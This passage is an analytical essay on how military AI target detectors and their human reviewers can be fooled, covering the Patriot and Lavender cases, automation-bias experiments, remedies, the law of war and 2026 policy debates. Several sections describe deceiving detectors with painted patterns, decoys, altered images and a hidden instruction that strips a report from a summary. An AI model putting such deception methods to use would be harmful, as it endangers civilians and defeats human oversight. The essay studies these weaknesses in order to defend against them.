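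A person approved this attack, and the process included a check. The check failed because a missing transponder reply could mean either a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. How much weight the missing reply deserved depends on how common each was. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 9 engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. At a ratio of roughly 4,000 to 1, if just 1% of friendly aircraft failed to reply, there would be 40 of them for every missile. "Missile" could have been the better guess only if the flight path was one that very few aircraft share, and the criteria were too broad for that.

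The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Nathan White, died. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that operators at two Patriot batteries had misidentified it. A second battery's agreement may not confirm an identification, because two systems of the same type can easily make the same mistake. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy missile system.

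*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense". That fits the British findings. The crew followed its training and rules, so replacing its members with more careful people might have changed little.

The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. That support is essential because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already controlled the decision to fire but lacked information that could have contradicted the screen. The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and none caused damage or deaths. The board wrote that a largely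 automatic protocol would be needed under heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

People can also err by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and shot it down. Navy officials stressed that the incident was preventable despite the pressure of operations, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

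### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and the aircraft's features partly or fully hidden.

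In each round, people first gave their own answer. Most then received a recommendation and were told that it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this source was either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. People could then keep their answer or switch.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for those with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, where a little knowledge leads people to trust AI too much and more knowledge corrects it. People also switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for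 those who got none right.

The curve is interesting, but I-shaped conclusions about soldiers don't follow from it.

The public's results may not apply directly to the army, because most people did the task badly. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, when guessing gives 2.5, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with an answer. Switching also wasn't always a mistake, since half the advice was right. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the curve for the most knowledgeable people is based partly on a very small group.

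Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The table covers the five easier rounds, in which the right answer was visible.

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
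| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when the advice was right, share of trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. They were also, sensibly, nearly twice as likely to switch when the source had been well tested, whereas the young civilians hardly reacted to this information.

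The last row of the table is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine, though Kahn and colleagues read it that way. With 236 cadets, five rounds each and AI advice in four ninths of the rounds, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the paper reports 516. The count therefore appears to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice. Most of the supposed rejections may be cadets who were right from the start.

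Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study can't show it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the civilians had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also spent only about 12 minutes on a survey, which may not predict how they would perform on a night shift in a war.

Both experiments probably understate the problem in one respect, because participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, whereas an analyst using Maven may see the yellow box first. The experiments also tested only errors of commission, so they don't measure how often people overlook a truck that the machine missed. Neither experiment measured anything like the 70% acceptance in the example above, which is only an illustration.

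### Lavender

The best-known claims about careless review concern Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, personnel often served as a "rubber stamp", and one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The army reportedly knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

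The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that reviews took seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept.

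These accounts are partly compatible, since a tired officer may not carry out the independent examination that the rules require. Outsiders have no review logs to check, so the claims about timing and errors rest on testimony, though it comes from several people with direct knowledge.

If the testimony is right, the review was too short and also checked the wrong thing. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked. Confirming that a target is a man would catch only the women among them, because a man's voice or face doesn't reveal whether he is a fighter, and spending twenty minutes on the same check would not have caught more. If commanders had decided that a 10% error rate was acceptable, the officers were carrying out a policy, so training them to resist automation bias would not have helped much.

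### What a person would notice

Whether a reviewer can catch a deception depends on what it was designed to fool and on what the reviewer looks at.

| Deception | Would a person notice? | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boldly patterned truck that the detector misses | Usually, but only by looking at video without a box | Regular searches of unflagged video |
| Image of an ambulance altered to register as a military truck | Yes, in a clear image, even though the altered pixels are invisible | Seeing the image before the label |
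| Marines under a cardboard box | Probably, if the box moves | Watching the video, not a still |
| Good dummy launcher | Often not | Thermal or radar data, or earlier images |
| Truck under a net | Often not | Radar, or video of the truck arriving |
| Hidden instruction that removes a report from a summary | No, because the report is missing | Reading some of the original documents |
| False entry in a target file | No, if the file is the only source | A source that doesn't draw on the file |

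Human review works best against computed patterns and pixel changes, which exploit differences between how models and people recognise things, and worst against old-fashioned dummies and false records. An enemy who knows that a person checks every target will therefore prefer a dummy. The enemy could also flood the detector with crude false targets, so that reviewers have less time to check the convincing ones.

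### Remedies and their evidence

An independent source of information is the best-supported remedy. Kahn and colleagues report that a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. The Tornado inquiry also supports this, since the British board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. The source has to be capable of contradicting the machine's output, so a second screen showing the same track is not enough.

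Software can make the reviewer's judgement more independent by hiding the model's label until the reviewer has looked at the image and entered their own. This takes longer, so an army might do it for every target near civilians and for a random sample of the rest. The experiments used this order, but they had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how large the benefit is.

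Forced justification requires reviewers to name evidence other than the model's output, such as "two men loaded a mortar at 14:10", before they can approve a target. This fits the finding about critical engagement and gives later investigators something to examine, but reviewers can fall into pasting the same sentence into every approval. Adding machine-generated explanations is less promising. The same 2025 review found that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

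A slower tempo helps if new information arrives during the wait, as it probably would have with the Tornado, but it also requires more staff. If each of the 145 alerts in the drone example needs five minutes, the work takes about 12 hours, or three analysts for a four-hour shift. When the enemy's nets and decoys raise the number to 212, the work takes nearly 18 hours, which requires more than four analysts for the same shift. If an army adds alerts without adding reviewers, each alert gets a shorter review, whatever the army's rules require.

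The British board found that the Patriot crews had not practised recognising false alarms, a gap that training on failures addresses. Horowitz and Kahn offer some indirect support for such training. Among people who did badly in practice, the share who used the algorithm's advice correctly rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. But this is a correlation, and a general course on AI is not the same as seeing how a particular detector fails on snow, nets or painted trucks.

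An army could also test how often its reviewers accept false alerts by planting some in their work, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If a team accepts 35 of 50, its true acceptance rate is about 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. The commander then knows that the review misses most false alerts and can change it before a real error occurs. The planted alerts should include convincing fakes, because otherwise a team that can reject only clumsy ones would score too well.

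Some of the cheapest remedies don't involve the supervisor. After the Tornado accident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Either might have alerted the Tornado's crew to the fault before the Patriot crew had to judge whether the aircraft was hostile.

### Ground combat, jamming and speed

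In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that autonomous weapons should not be used in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which from context and behaviour. Ramos thinks more data won't enable a model to make this judgement, because it compares patterns and doesn't understand the scene. He accepts that autonomy may work in emptier places, such as the open ocean or structured airspace.

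Ramos's own story complicates his case for leaving the decision to people. In August 2009, after twenty hours of fighting, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to approaching enemy fighters. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos says software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, and he wants machines to inform the decision without making it. That is reasonable, but it assumes that people judge such situations better than machines do, and one honest account of a human error can't establish that. The Tornado was also shot down in the kind of airspace where he expects autonomy to work best.

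Those who favour more autonomy argue that an enemy can make human approval impossible. If jamming cuts the link to a drone, nobody can approve its final choice of target, and an army that insists on approval loses the drone. The argument is strong for a drone that must search for targets beyond radio range. It is weaker where the drone trails a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam, or where a pilot can mark the target before the link fails. But a pilot who marks a target in advance approves only what is visible at the time. If a civilian walks up to a marked truck after the link fails, the pilot may have no way to call off the attack.

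The argument from speed is most convincing in air defence. If twelve missiles arrive within two minutes and a crew needs one minute to examine each, it can examine only two. If every shot needed the crew's approval, most of the missiles would hit. The crew can still set limits beforehand, for example by allowing automatic fire only at objects faster than any aircraft in the area, and go back to approving each shot when the attack ends.

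Speed is a much weaker reason to skip careful review in a planned attack than in missile defence. A defender has to respond before an incoming missile hits, but an attacker usually chooses when to strike a building. Hitting 1,000 targets in a day may bring a military advantage because the enemy has less time to hide or respond. But a commander who wants that advantage can hire more reviewers, start checking earlier or leave doubtful targets for the next day.

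## Law and policy on autonomous weapons and human judgement

No treaty in force deals specifically with weapons that an enemy can fool, but the general law of war (international humanitarian law) applies to them as to any other weapon. Most of its rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds every state. These rules bind states and people, not machines, so if a fooled weapon kills someone, the legal outcome depends on what its users knew and did.

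### What an attacker has to do

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, combatants and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. In case of doubt, attackers must treat people, and buildings such as houses and schools, as civilian. A detector only produces a score, so whoever sets the threshold at 0.5 is deciding how much doubt to accept, perhaps without realising that this is a legal decision. Where real targets are rare, most alerts can be wrong, so a score above the threshold can't be enough to settle the doubt.

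The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. In the earlier example of a drone over a district with 10,000 vehicles, the enemy's nets and decoys cut the share of approved targets that were real from 81% to 28%. This reduces the average military advantage of each strike to about a third of what it was, while just as many people live next to the target. Some strikes that were barely proportionate therefore become disproportionate. A commander who doesn't know about the decoys will go on using the old estimate.

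Precaution is the most important legal duty for people using a deceivable weapon. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so staff with a thermal camera overhead and an hour to spare have to do more than a crew under missile attack. If a drone will lose its radio link before it strikes, its users can't call off the attack once the link is gone, so they have to meet the duty beforehand, for example by sending the drone only where there are no civilians.

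None of these three rules mentions fooled sensors, but the duty to verify covers them, because verifying a target includes considering whether the enemy may have faked the evidence. The law doesn't require the attacker to be right, though. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, and the judges assessed his decision by how the situation looked to him at the time.

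The same standard protects a commander who is fooled once by a good dummy. It offers less protection after a red team or an earlier strike has shown that a certain pattern fools the model. This gives armies a reason not to look for weaknesses, since an army that never looks can more easily claim that it didn't know of any.

### Reviewing a weapon before it is used

Legal review should remove some of that incentive. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state doesn't have to publish the result, and no outside body checks it. The Pentagon's own rules also require legal reviews.

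Reviewers can examine a rifle's design once, but retraining can change every weight in a learned model, so the version in service may not be the one they examined. Reviewers also judge a weapon by its normal or expected use and don't have to foresee every possible misuse. The treaty leaves open whether enemy deception counts as normal use. It surely should, because armies have always hidden and faked things, and a detector that works only on an enemy who isn't hiding has little military use. But a reviewer who sees only results on undisturbed images could approve the weapon without breaking any explicit rule.

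### When an enemy makes a model hit civilians

Suppose soldiers paint a computed pattern on the roofs of civilian buses. To a person it looks like an odd decoration, but the enemy's attack drones label the buses "rocket launcher", and one drone kills 30 passengers. The soldiers wanted the deaths to turn opinion against the enemy. No such case is publicly known.

The pattern on the buses doesn't fit the definition of perfidy, because it makes protected people look like a target. The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by perfidy, which means leading the opponent to believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intention of betraying that trust. The standard example is a soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots.

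A ruse is a trick that misleads the enemy without breaking any rule of the law of war. The protocol's examples include camouflage, decoys and false information. The table applies these definitions to several ways of fooling a detector, though courts haven't ruled on any of these methods.

| Trick | Probable status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pattern makes an army truck disappear from the detector's output | Lawful ruse | It is camouflage and claims no protection |
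| A dummy launcher stands in an empty field | Lawful ruse | The protocol allows decoys |
| A dummy launcher stands beside an inhabited block of flats | Probably unlawful | Defenders must take feasible care to keep civilians away from likely targets |
| A pattern makes an army truck register as an ambulance, and its crew then opens fire | Probably perfidy | It abuses legal protection in order to kill |
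| A pattern makes a civilian bus register as a launcher | Probably unlawful, but not perfidy | It exposes civilians to attack |

Whether the ambulance case counts as perfidy is open to dispute, but the better reading is that it does. Perfidy involves the opponent's trust, and a model doesn't trust anyone, so on a literal reading a pattern that only a machine classifies as an ambulance can't be perfidious. But people set the drone to spare ambulances because the law requires it, and the trick exploits their compliance. If it were lawful to abuse the protection of ambulances to fool machines, armies would soon stop programming their machines to spare ambulances.

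The truck whose pattern makes a detector label it "bus" is a borderline case. The protocol lists pretending to be civilian as an example of perfidy, but the ban applies only if the pretence is used to kill, injure or capture. A crew that uses the false label to get close and open fire probably breaks the ban, but delivering fuel under it probably doesn't. A pattern that makes the detector output nothing is legally safer.

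The soldiers who painted the buses may themselves have carried out an attack on civilians, even though the enemy's drone fired the missile. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and painting a roof isn't violent. But if the same soldiers had hacked the drone and steered it into the bus, hardly anyone would doubt that this was an attack. In *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?* (2024), an article on countermeasures against military AI, Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes a test based on foreseeable harm to decide when an attacker's legal responsibilities should pass to the person behind the countermeasure.

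This test is easy to apply to the buses, where the soldiers foresaw and wanted the deaths, but harder to apply to an ordinary crew that hides its truck. The drone may go on searching and hit the bus behind it. That is foreseeable in a general way, but nobody has ever treated putting up a camouflage net as an attack on whatever the enemy hits instead. The crew also can't test its pattern on the enemy's model, so it may not know whether the truck will go undetected or be classified as something else. The test therefore works only if it requires the harm to be fairly specific and likely.

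Holding the painters responsible shouldn't excuse the drone's users, because under the protocol one side's violations don't release the other from its duties towards civilians. If the users had a second sensor that would have shown a bus and didn't use it, they may have failed to take feasible precautions. But if the pattern was new and every available image showed a launcher, they may have broken no rule.

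Criminal guilt requires more than a failed precaution. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake about a bus isn't a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for attacks on civilians in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. The UN mission on the Minab strike also relied on recklessness. A commander who keeps launching the same drones after they have hit two painted buses could meet that standard. A state is responsible for its forces' violations even if no individual is guilty, but it owes nothing under this rule if its forces took every feasible precaution. The passengers' families would then have a claim only against the side that painted the buses.

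### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers both autonomy and deception. The 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats explained in 2018 that the phrase doesn't require manual control of each attack. An officer can exercise the judgement beforehand, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release the weapon.

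Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who use autonomous weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. An officer may judge the area and the target type well and still not know that a painted pattern will defeat the detector.

The testing rules address deception by requiring weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), already included enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, and its full list also contains jamming, spoofing and decoys. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, points to limits on the area in which a weapon may operate and a way to terminate its use as further safeguards (Gallego,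 2026). Such limits reduce the damage even if the model is completely wrong.

Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service. Several kinds of weapon don't need this extra review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles and similar threats
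- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but not the legal review. The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber tools.

These exemptions depend on how autonomous a weapon is, regardless of how easily an enemy can fool it. A drone counts as semi-autonomous if its pilot marks a truck before the link fails, even though its tracker may then drift to another vehicle. Maven isn't a weapon, so it needs no senior review either, even if staff rely heavily on its labels. The Minab strike would not have needed senior review, because officers selected the target and the missile flew to it.

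Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly officials apply the review. The Pentagon disclosed little when a reporter asked about it over several months in 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that it was due by early September. The 2023 rules described here may therefore already have changed. One aim of the update, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the concern also extends to harm to American and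 allied troops, which is sensible because a fooled weapon can hit its own side.

A faster process would do little harm if the Pentagon dropped only a duplicate signature, but dropping tests against an adapting opponent would remove the directive's most useful rule on deception. The title of Tan's article indicates that there is also a case for updating the directive's definitions without overhauling them. Congress may act separately. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

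### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also restrict the use of its model by contract. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today describes as "unprecedented coercive actions". It labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage or spying.

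Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's leading models aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He didn't rule out such weapons permanently, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

The Pentagon replied that it didn't want weapons without human involvement, but that no company should dictate how the armed forces operate. The objection to companies dictating terms has some merit, because elected governments, not companies, answer for military decisions, and a commander can't ask a supplier's permission in the middle of a battle. But a supplier knows its product's faults better than the buyer does, and makers of other military equipment routinely state the conditions in which their products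 are safe to use.

The evidence on deception supports Amodei's reliability argument. In tests by Nie and colleagues, altered images made Claude Opus 4.8 miss nearly all unsafe pictures. Fooling a drone's camera is harder than altering an image file, but a model with that weakness is a poor choice for selecting targets on its own. But Anthropic's refusal wouldn't have affected most small attack drones, which use compact vision models from other suppliers. The reliability argument also weakens as models improve, unlike the moral objection to letting any machine decide to kill.

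Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked some of the Pentagon's measures, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related one. OpenAI published part of its agreement with the Pentagon, which bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The published text cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by date. That may preserve the directive's testing requirements for this contract, but where the limit on directing weapons depends on Pentagon policy, the Pentagon could loosen it by changing that policy.

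### The draft rules in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has been drafting possible rules. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers autonomous weapons but not software that only recommends targets.

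The draft repeats the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should review significant changes to how a weapon identifies targets, which would help with retrained models. They should also test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators and try to prevent automation bias. The draft doesn't mention enemy deception, so on this point it is weaker than the directive issued by the United States, a country that opposes a binding treaty.

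One of the draft's prohibitions could still cover deception. It bans using a weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. If an opponent can make a drone hit an object by painting a pattern on that object, the drone's users arguably can't anticipate the effects. A state that wants to keep such drones would reply that an enemy can mislead any weapon, so the ban must mean something narrower, and the draft doesn't settle which reading is correct.

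The limits it recommends differ greatly in how well they survive deception. Suppose a drone may attack only military vehicles, within five kilometres of a given point, for 30 minutes, and no more than four times. If a pattern fools its detector completely, the restriction to military vehicles is worthless, because the detector was enforcing it. The other three limits still hold, because they rely on a position fix, a clock and a counter. The drone can hit at most four wrong targets, all of them inside an area its users could have checked for civilians. (An enemy who falsifies its satellite navigation could defeat the area limit as well.)

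The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. By then the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, a UN transcript shows. Turkey stated that such phrases create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control, according to another UN transcript. A phrase that can be read this way will not by itself make any state change how it operates its weapons.

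### The review conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty hoped the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, would open formal negotiations. In August, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had said the conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

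About 100 countries supported legally binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but according to Jurist, that figure includes states merely open to negotiating. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters, arguing that the existing law of war wasn't designed for automated targeting decisions.

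The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons and objected to the conference's procedure. Both positions have some basis, since the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution still apply when a drone is deceived. But those duties don't specify how much testing against deception is enough, and a new agreement could.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how a proposal for a binding protocol was weakened over a week, though Løvold openly favours a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating the protocol by 2028. By Friday, the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, it had become an instrument to be negotiated by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions".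 Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, the phrase had been removed and "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate".

Under the resulting mandate, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the mandate a significant step after a decade of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Because the group works by consensus, Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028.

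The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects the operator can't predict, and those that target people. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the first ban as covering unpredictability that arises "either by design or during use", so it might cover a weapon whose model an enemy can fool. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* argues that users of these weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike. Deception makes this worse, because an enemy who fools the model may know what the weapon will strike when its user doesn't. The second ban would rule out attacks on a farmer misclassified as a fighter, but not on the farmer's pickup misclassified as a military vehicle.

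Some observers and former military officials suggest negotiating a treaty outside the CCW so that no single state could veto it. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) were negotiated this way. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, so a similar treaty on autonomous weapons might not bind the countries that build most of them.

### Human control in American and Chinese statements

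Bessent announced the agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions while delegates in Geneva were still arguing. The agreement doesn't specify how much a person must know or do, so an officer who approves a target after a glance counts as involved. On 24 November, Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

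China has been more specific in Geneva, though not stricter. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined by five features: they are lethal, operate without any human control throughout the task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost no weapons. On that reading, a drone that attacks painted buses would remain acceptable as long as its operator could stop it, even if nothing on the screen gave the operator a reason to do so.
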